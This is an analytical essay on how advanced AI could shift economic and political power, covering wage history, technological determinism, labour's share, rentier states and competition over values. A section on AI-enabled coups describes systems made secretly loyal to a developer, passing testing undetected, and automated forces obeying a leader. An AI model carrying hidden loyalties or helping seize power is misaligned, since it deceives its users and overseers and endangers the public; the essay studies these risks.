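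Crafts still finds that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker until after 1830. But if he is right, the industrial revolution isn't an example of machines taking income from workers on a large scale. It also offers only limited support for optimism about AI, because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. People could find it much harder to adjust to a technology that raised output ten times as fast, and we can learn little from British history about how they would fare.

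Other critics object more to the proposals in *Power and Progress* than to its wage data. Noah Smith, in *Book review: "Power and Progress"*, is not convinced that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. A Cato Institute reviewer, in a piece also titled *Power and Progress*, accuses Acemoglu and Johnson of using economic history uncritically to justify a new Leviathan advised by certain MIT economists. Another Cato Institute review objects that they define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, which blurs the difference between a government command and a private choice.

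These are good reasons to worry about who would do the steering, but they don't show that wages follow productivity automatically. Allen disagrees with Acemoglu and Johnson about what ended the wage stagnation. If capital accumulation was enough, people could leave the next transition to the market and wait for wages to rise. If unions and votes were necessary, workers would have to keep the power these gave them while AI was taking over their work. In both accounts employers still needed workers, which advanced AI might change.

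### Whether anyone can choose

All of this might not matter if nobody can change the course of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make that argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They say humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than a captain steering a ship, and that it will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides.

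Barnett and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. First, inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Second, isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI able to replace workers entirely is inevitable, because it will outcompete AI that only assists them. For example, a cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, while a factory can build enough robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

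In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that convergence is much looser than this. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though handcarts need no draught animals. Roman builders had a concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly 2,000 years. Drago's examples show that a useful technology can go unused or disappear, but not that a society can deliberately give one up, since Mesoamericans don't seem to have considered carts and rejected them.

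Attempts to hold back a technology are a better test, and one awkward case that Barnett and colleagues discuss is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, but the country built far fewer. They answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and oil worked about as well for nearly the same price. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison, since those had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Similarly, Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, and the US government failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

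The other case is human cloning, which Barnett and colleagues accept as an apparently genuine counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about one generation ago.

Both answers are plausible, but they narrow the claim from technology in general to only technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because whenever a society holds back from a technology, a determinist can say that its advantage wasn't decisive. Determinists could avoid this by listing the decisive technologies in advance. AI that can do most human work would certainly be on such a list, so determinists may well be right that somebody will eventually build it.

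That still leaves much to decide, because governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, as Barnett and colleagues concede. If early decisions can last as long as the arguments about lock-in suggest, a twenty-year delay could matter enormously, because different people might be in power when the technology arrived. Nuclear weapons did spread, but only nine states have them, and none used one in war in the eighty years after 1945. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that its inevitability is not what curtails human agency.

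People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for years while it was too expensive to compete, and it now rivals fossil fuels on cost. Firms can do this too, so a technology's path may look natural later even though one industry's marketing shaped it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because the electricity industry influenced consumers decades ago.

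Andreessen's manifesto unexpectedly undercuts the claim that technology's course is inevitable. He complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission" and warns that the same ideas will be used against fusion. His anger at the precautionary principle makes little sense unless he thinks it has an effect. He and Mechanize agree that people should build faster, but he sees restraint as a real danger, while Mechanize sees it as nearly hopeless.

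Drago makes a similar point about Mechanize, which is trying to recruit engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable. He compares this to Marx writing a pamphlet to incite a revolution that Marx considered a law of history. The comparison is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and they want it sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures and abundance. But this reason depends on automation being good for people, and it could be inevitable without being good for them.

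### Markets and the four conditions

Markets come closest to meeting the competence condition. They are a very good way to find out what people with money want and to supply it cheaply, and Hayek explains why a ministry would usually do worse. But prices don't reflect dangers that nobody has to pay for. Nor can we use them to decide whether a digital mind should have rights, because the answer isn't local knowledge that someone already has.

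Whether markets meet the aim condition depends on who has money and whose work is in demand. As long as firms need most people as customers and workers, the profit motive protects those people fairly well, just as it gives a shopkeeper a reason to be careful about the food he sells. In the economy where one person owns 99% of everything, firms would make most of their money by pleasing that person. Competition law and widely spread ownership are therefore better reasons to rely on markets than any chief executive's good intentions.

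Markets don't meet the inclusion condition on their own. Redistribution can give poor people some weight, and laws can protect animals or reserve resources for later generations. These measures can work well alongside markets, but they come from voters, courts and governments.

Dissatisfied customers can correct a single firm by going elsewhere, but they cannot leave techno-capital as a whole, so the public can correct it only through law, if at all. This makes the inevitability argument an odd one for an optimist to use. If no government could change techno-capital's course, people would have no remedy for a terrible outcome, and their reliance on it would be resignation rather than warranted trust. If governments can change its course, a market under a good government might deserve a fair amount of trust, but people would have to trust the government too.

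## Why do governments and firms answer to ordinary people, and could AI end that?

Anyone who relies on markets also relies on governments to keep serving the people they rule. Many governments do, at least roughly, perhaps because voters and officials hold better values than their ancestors did. But governments have also had little choice, because they needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Leverage is people's ability to make institutions serve them because those institutions need their work, taxes, service or consent. If leverage is the main reason governments serve people, AI that does the work instead could remove that reason, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

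*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and large companies look after people for two reasons. People bring in money, usually through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes its citizens' earnings gains from good schools, roads and courts, because these make citizens more productive. Silicon Valley companies gave their programmers free meals and laundry because competitors were trying to hire them away.

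*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of political rights. Following the historian Charles Tilly, it argues that states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to fund schools and let more people take part in politics. In its view, this also helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations after autocratic governments began investing in education. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

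A ruler who needs people may still treat them badly. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies were hierarchical and patriarchal. Those societies depended on peasants for nearly all their food, but peasants could seldom refuse to work. Weapons also mattered. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. So people have leverage only if they can withhold something the ruler needs, or hurt him if he ignores them.

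Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas and greater wealth with making states care more about people. AI would probably increase wealth, but its effect on those ideas is hard to predict. Drago and Laine think most people underrate incentives, but they don't estimate how much each cause contributed, and the strength of their argument depends on that.

### Economy, culture and state

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues say people keep these systems serving them deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate action, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society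 without it.

People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns a living herself. If AI did all this work, the money would by default go to whoever owned the AI.

Firms would have strong reasons to make the change. A company that kept people in charge of every decision could lose to one that didn't. Companies can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also means paying minimum wages and payroll taxes and following safety rules. The change could begin before AI was ready. If employers expected a job to disappear, they would stop training people for it and put the money into automation, which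 would make the job more likely to disappear.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, or become much richer, but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

Their argument about culture starts from evolution. Ideas compete to spread, and some harm the people who hold them. But an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited the damage. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watched, a harmful idea might no longer depend on healthy people to spread. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it,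 newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is weaker evidence than the economic figures, because Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it fascinating, so people were still doing much of the selecting.

Losing leverage over the state would matter most. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them productive. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders. Legislators might still vote on laws, but AI systems might draft, interpret and advise on them, until few people could follow what the government was doing.

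Kulveit and colleagues argue that if one of these three systems stopped serving people, its connections to the other two could spread the harm as easily as correct it. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their profits for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem to another system. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, that would solve the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, giving it leverage over them. If citizens tried to protect themselves by giving voters more power, the government would become more exposed to whatever AI was doing to public opinion.

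### How small labour's share could become

How much leverage workers keep depends partly on how easily machines can replace them. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) say they think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They expect him to be right once robots can do the work, because extra capital will then be useful without extra workers.

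Economists often describe production with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is the weight on capital. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2.

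If wages equal labour's marginal productivity, labour's share of income is (1 − *a*)*L*^*r* divided by the expression in square brackets. If σ = 2, then *r* = 1/2, and with *a* = 1/3 and labour fixed at 1, labour's share is 2/(2 + √*K*). The wage is proportional to 2 + √*K*, so it keeps rising as capital grows. We can also set *L* to zero to see how much output a general strike would eliminate.

| Capital | Output | Wage (start = 1) | Labour's share | Output lost in a general strike |
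|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 17% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 1,156 | 34 | 2% | 4% |

Automation can raise wages a long way while workers lose their leverage over firms and governments. Workers in the bottom row earn 34 times as much as they did at the start, but a strike by all of them would cost the owners of capital hardly anything. A government that taxed all income at the same rate would get only 2% of its revenue from wages.

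When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1, more capital makes labour more valuable. At σ = 0.5, multiplying capital by 100 would raise labour's share of income to 99.5%, and a general strike would stop all production. The evidence suggests that σ has been below 1 so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. But they predict that sufficiently advanced AI will push σ above 1, so past estimates can't settle what will happen.

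If AI is a perfect substitute for people, wages need not rise at all. Output is then a weighted sum of capital and labour, such as ⅓*K* + ⅔*L*. Another worker adds ⅔ to output however many machines there are, so the wage stays the same. Labour's share of output falls to 2% after capital grows 100-fold, and to 0.02% after 10,000-fold growth.

Wages could also fall. Drago and Laine repeat several mechanisms that Matthew Barnett of Mechanize has described. One is that human and machine workers may have to share a resource in fixed supply, such as land. If land always received a third of income and the total workforce, including machines, grew 100-fold, the wage would drop to about 22% of its old level. Trammell and Patel put the present share of natural resources at around 5%, and at that share the wage would fall by only about a fifth. Barnett's more serious worry is that no employer would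 pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, which could be less than the person needs to live on.

Wages might rise first and collapse later. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow while people are still needed for some tasks and then plunge before the last tasks are automated. In another of their scenarios, automation stalls and wages recover. Workers could therefore infer little from a long period of rising pay about whether they would keep their leverage.

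If most income came from capital, the distribution of capital would largely determine who was rich. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that full automation could raise the income coefficient to around 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Owning a typical family home would not help much, because it would be of no use in automated production.

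They conclude that a steep, progressive and preferably worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, but they say governments would find it hard to collect. Today a factory needs skilled workers nearby, but a fully automated one could go almost anywhere. If capital doubled every year, investors could move most of their wealth out of a high-tax country within a year just by building their new machines elsewhere.

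### Objections to the capital forecast

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but denies that this would bring the share to 100%. He argues that labour's share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if capital keeps growing faster than the workforce forever. He calls this a knife-edge, and says the AI policy writer Séb Krier has reached much the same conclusion.

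His second condition is hard to meet, as the example with an elasticity of 2 shows. The return on capital falls as machines multiply, though never below a third of its starting level. Suppose that machines earn 12% a year at first, and that owners need at least 9%, of which 5% replaces worn-out machines and 4% rewards them for waiting. They would stop adding capital once it had grown about 2.6-fold, and labour would still receive 56% of income. Capital would grow without limit only if the starting return were above 27%. Albrecht also argues that fast progress makes last year's AI obsolete. If equipment lost a fifth of its value every year, that threshold would rise to 72%.

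Trammell and Patel would probably answer that they expect such returns, since they think interest rates in a fully automated economy will be many times higher than 5%. So the disagreement is largely about how productive machines will be once they can build and maintain each other, and nobody has data on that. The answer greatly affects how much leverage workers would keep. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income could settle at 60% or 70%. If labour kept 30% of income, a general strike in this model would still cut output by about half.

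Albrecht's Economic Forces article also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as their labour still matters, because they earn more when they have more machines to work with. In the row of the table where capital is 100, a tax that halved the capital would cut wages by about a quarter, but paying workers one tenth of the remaining capital income would more than make up for the loss. His objection is therefore a good one if the government wastes the revenue, but weaker if it shares the revenue out.

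In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One such assumption is that owners will keep what they own. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sees a contradiction in assuming that AI will be able to do everything while property law stays the same. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. His point about property is hard to dismiss, but it isn't reassuring, because if property rights gave way, ownership would depend on who controlled the police and the army.

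### Soldiers and police

Rulers have needed loyal soldiers and police even more urgently than they have needed taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could end this dependence, and that a government with automated forces and surveillance could also break up a protest before it grew.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors that could let a few people seize power suddenly and without much human help. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers, who might put the law first, with AI systems that obey the leaders personally. Someone involved in developing a system could make it secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve its users. And a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the strongest systems, which would give them abilities in planning or weapons development that nobody else could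 match.

This danger could arrive well before the economic one. Armies and police forces employ a small part of the workforce, so a leader could automate them while most people still had jobs and paid taxes. A coup of this kind would require AI that reliably obeys a particular person, and if that loyalty were hidden, it would also have to go undetected in testing. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the case for taking it seriously rests on what AI might be able to do and on how much past coups depended on human cooperation.

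Many specialists share the general worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Each expert rated the severity of the risks in their own field, from a list of 24. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave power centralisation 3.47 if governments and companies carried on as usual, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by late 2030 at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), or 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included power centralisation, behind only weapons and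 cyberattacks.

These figures cover more than the risk of a coup. The study's definition of power centralisation also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of over $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic. So an expert who expected a few companies to grow enormously rich could have given a high rating without expecting anyone to seize power. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

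Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power even if production no longer needs them, because people also have power if they can do enough damage, and AI may spread destructive abilities widely. They hope for a version of this that would give people a say in how laws are made without endangering the world. They don't describe how it would work, and it is hard to imagine a weapon that would deter a state with robot soldiers but be safe in the hands of every angry citizen. Drago and Laine expect AI to make revolts less threatening, because the state could spot rebels early and use cheap autonomous drones against them.

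### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing many people. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents from a resource such as oil. Such countries tend to have poorer populations and worse government than their resources would suggest, which is known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine, who named the intelligence curse after it, propose using the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies to tell when the intelligence curse has begun. That share was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022. They would expect it to climb towards the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%).

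The evidence from oil states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. In some of their tests, it made the country more democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of revenues that foreign companies had been keeping.

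If Ross and Andersen are right, oil's effect on a government depends on who receives the money. That fits the leverage argument quite well, since oil would free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only once the ruler was getting the revenue. AI profits might likewise affect a government differently depending on whether they went to the treasury or stayed with private owners. If Haber and Menaldo are right, the oil analogy loses most of its support, and independence from taxpayers may do much less harm than Drago and Laine fear.

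Oil income alone can't explain why child mortality fell much further in Oman than in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of the two countries by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil wealth.

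Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as in Oman, bought support with public services. Omanis had to pose a threat to get these services, but they didn't have to pay taxes. This makes the comparison more worrying for AI, because AI might give rulers machines that could put down a revolt, which oil never did.

Institutions can also limit the harm from resource wealth. Drago and Laine report a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* argues that certain resource rents cause harm by encouraging patronage and rent-seeking, and that more impartial institutions can reduce this harm.

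Norway is the best-known success. It had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A country that is well governed when AI arrives could reasonably hope to do the same. But Norway's citizens still have a good deal of leverage, because about 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than oil and Norwegians staff the ministries, the police and the army. Norway's success shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall, but not how they would cope if the state hardly needed anybody. Rentier states also have some reason to develop their people's skills, because oil eventually runs out. A state living on AI would have less.

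### Would people resist?

Discussions of gradual disempowerment tend to assume that people would lose their influence without much resistance. The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects to this assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He accuses Kulveit and colleagues, among others, of technological determinism, the position that Mechanize defends. He says that every feedback loop in their account makes the problem worse, and that they leave out feedback that slows change, such as protest movements, political conflict and governments reversing their policies.

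He also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. His example is a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A belief that AI was about to take away people's jobs and votes could set off a similar upheaval while they still had both. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, as opposed to the technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development.

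The tobacco example partly supports Jedlička. The industry influenced governments for decades, but many eventually restricted advertising, and smoking declined. He is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete. But he is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss ways to limit AI's influence and strengthen human control, though they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. People will probably resist, but that doesn't mean they will win. They would have the best chance early on, while a strike could still stop the economy and soldiers could still refuse to fire. But automation could make most people richer during this same period, so that they see little reason to act.

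A more hopeful reply is that votes, property and law could outlast the economic need for workers. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses. If machines did all the work, this reason for limiting redistribution would disappear, and voters might also see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel compare democracy to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work. When work became easier, people gained weight, and the remedy was to exercise at the gym rather than go back to farm labor.

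Pensioners are the best evidence for this view. In rich democracies, many retired people do no paid work and receive far more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners' votes, savings and legal rights protect them well, so economic need can't be the only thing that makes governments answer to people. But pensioners live among working people who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves, and their governments still depend on those workers. We don't know how well a vote would protect people if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position and the state had no other reason to honour an election result.

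Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might survive, but they fear that the results would matter less as AI systems took over drafting and enforcing laws. Whether law can replace leverage probably depends on who enforces it. A judge's ruling against a president has force because officials and soldiers are willing to act on it. If AI systems did their jobs, the ruling would have force only if those systems followed the law when the president told them not to.

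### Which reasons would remain

Because rulers needed taxes and firms needed staff and customers, ordinary people had leverage over them, which helped both meet the aim condition whatever their motives. On Hardin's account of trust, advanced AI could simultaneously remove most people's reason to trust them. To keep trusting a government, citizens would then need better evidence of what its leaders valued, or laws that bound those leaders whatever they valued. The government's past good conduct would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the government needed its citizens then.

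Leverage has never done much to widen the group of those whose interests count. Animals and future generations have none, and people who could not work, vote or fight have often had to rely on the sympathy of those who could. Advanced AI might put most of humanity in that position. Shareholders in AI companies would be the safest, followed by citizens of democracies that could tax those companies. People in poor countries would have much less protection. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, which Trammell and Patel attribute to the poorest countries' large supply of underused labour. Full automation would make that labour worth far less to investors, and the workers could not vote in the countries where AI companies paid their taxes.

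## Would long competition keep or remove the things people value?

Suppose ordinary people somehow kept their property and their votes after AI took over their work, and every AI system faithfully served its owner. Owners with different aims would still compete for energy and territory, perhaps for thousands of years. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what this would do to the things people care about, such as pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and consciousness itself. Competition favors power, which isn't the same as goodness. If people can keep giving up a little goodness for a little more power, those who do so should end up in charge. Anyone who relies on techno-capital to meet the aim condition therefore needs to explain why a process that nobody directs would reward good outcomes.

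The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people who have uploaded their minds to computers and can copy and edit them. Humour, art and play may have evolved partly as ways to show off health and intelligence. If uploads could prove their abilities more easily, those who dropped their hobbies and worked all the time would earn more and make more copies of themselves. In a more extreme version, uploads hand over one mental function after another to specialised software until nobody is left who experiences anything, though the economy could keep growing.

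Competition has already led humanity to a way of life that few people would have chosen. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, since farming eventually made cities and modern medicine possible, though the foragers who lost their land did not benefit from them.

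Modern life seems to contradict this picture, because countries keep many customs and laws that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, most people now earn far more than they need to survive, so they can spend some of it on what they value. That surplus could disappear if growth reaches physical limits while the population keeps rising. Second, technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to weed out less efficient ways of living at each stage, but that would change if progress slowed.

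### Competitive values without competitive workers

Carlsmith expects that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive, and he doesn't think people's taste for human priests and poets will change this much. But he separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When a mother hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the labour, her love directs it, and the children are what she values, whether or not they are good at fighting.

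In the same way, a person might own an AI system that earns money and defends her property as well as any other AI could. She could then spend the proceeds on her family, on music or on strangers. Her values would survive even though nobody would pay for her work. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, partly because it treats values as something that can be separated from a person and given to a machine. It also assumes that she keeps her property, which she may not be able to do once people lose their leverage. Still, the example shows that human values won't necessarily disappear if human jobs do. How her values fare in competition depends on whether they make her AI less effective than the AI of someone who wants something else.

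### Races that everyone would rather stop

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is probably the best-known account of how competition destroys what people value. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, and if they all copy him, their profits fall to zero again.

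Competition is negative-sum when an available agreement would leave every participant better off, which gives them all a reason to want one. Arms races often fit this description, since both sides would be just as safe with smaller arsenals and could spend the savings on something else.

Real fishers have managed this without a government forcing them. Assadi retells the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

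States find it harder to bind themselves. A country that wins concessions in a treaty may use its new strength to demand more, and its rival knows this. Assadi discusses several remedies, such as having countries deposit large sums that they lose if they cheat, or having rivals jointly build machines to enforce the deal. With the second remedy, each side must be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that would look sound to experts reading the code but secretly give false results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

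AI systems might make such agreements much easier if they could read each other's code and prove what they would do. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly for this reason. Assadi doubts it, because today's AI systems are nearly as hard to read as a brain, and future technology could help liars as much as inspectors. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this kind of competition than about any other, since nobody wants the waste.

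### Values that want only to grow

An agreement can't help if one competitor likes the outcome that everyone else wants to avoid. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate this problem clearly enough from negative-sum competition. He explains it using the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in some games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too.

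Suppose people own 99% of the world's resources and an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips owns 1%. People can save, invest and arm themselves just as the AI does, and later use their resources for things they value more than paperclips. If these strategies work as well for people as for the AI, people can expect to keep about 99% of future resources.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a competitor that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls such values locust-like, a name he later regretted because it compares these beings to pests. Suppose that burning a galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would hate to do this because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, so people could make a deal with it that neither side will burn galaxies. The locusts would have no reason to accept such a deal, because they want to burn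 the galaxy.

This may slightly overstate the case. War would slow the locusts' growth too, so they might accept a border to avoid it. But they would burn everything on their side, and would respect the border only as long as doing so helped them grow.

Agents with values like a locust's can appear without anyone designing them. For example, someone who wants money in order to help people may come to want it for its own sake, and will then stop giving it away. If competition rewards this change, it will push many agents towards locust values, even if none adopts them completely.

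### Hanson's model of a race through space

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models what such pressure might do to colonists who spread from star to star, gathering resources at each one and then launching ships towards the next. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. The colonists differ in what they want, and no authority tells them how to behave.

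Let *R* be the resources a colony has gathered when it launches, *C* the cost of each ship, and *A* the number of ships it has to launch for one to survive the journey. At the frontier, where nearly every star is still empty, a colony founds on average

*G* = *R*/(*CA*)

new colonies. Suppose one ship in a hundred survives. A colony that waits until it can afford 1,000 ships founds ten colonies. A rival that leaves as soon as it can afford 100 founds only one, but its descendants reach the next stars sooner. As long as *G* is above 1, some colonists can leave earlier or fly further and still not die out, so they pull ahead. The process settles down only when those at the front travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, with *G* equal to 1. Each colony at the front then puts enormous effort into replacing itself exactly once.

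Agreements would be hard to enforce there. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argues that whether our descendants plunder space or take care of it will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

Selection in Hanson's model works only over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his short hops with a plan for long-range settlement that would need only a few generations and limited resources. A civilisation that sent ships directly to distant galaxies would give competition much less opportunity to change its values. But the long-range plan isn't designed for speed, and rivals within the civilisation might still race each other.

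Colonists with good values might also copy the fastest strategy and put off enjoying the results. Assadi credits Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, with making the first argument of this kind in 2012. A ship that builds colonies has to carry a huge amount of information anyway, so an added instruction to create happy lives once the race is over would weigh almost nothing. By Shulman's rough estimate, it might slow the ship by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, the ship would be about four light-days behind a locust's. Because the universe is expanding, ships can reach only a limited number of galaxies, so this difference can't build up forever. Hanson replied that the strategy could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

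The disagreement is partly about physics, specifically how much faster colonists could spread through space by burning everything behind the frontier. If doing so increases speed by a trillionth, good colonists lose practically nothing by refusing. If it increases speed by 1%, the "locusts" who do it will be 100 million light years ahead by the time the good colonists have travelled 10 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

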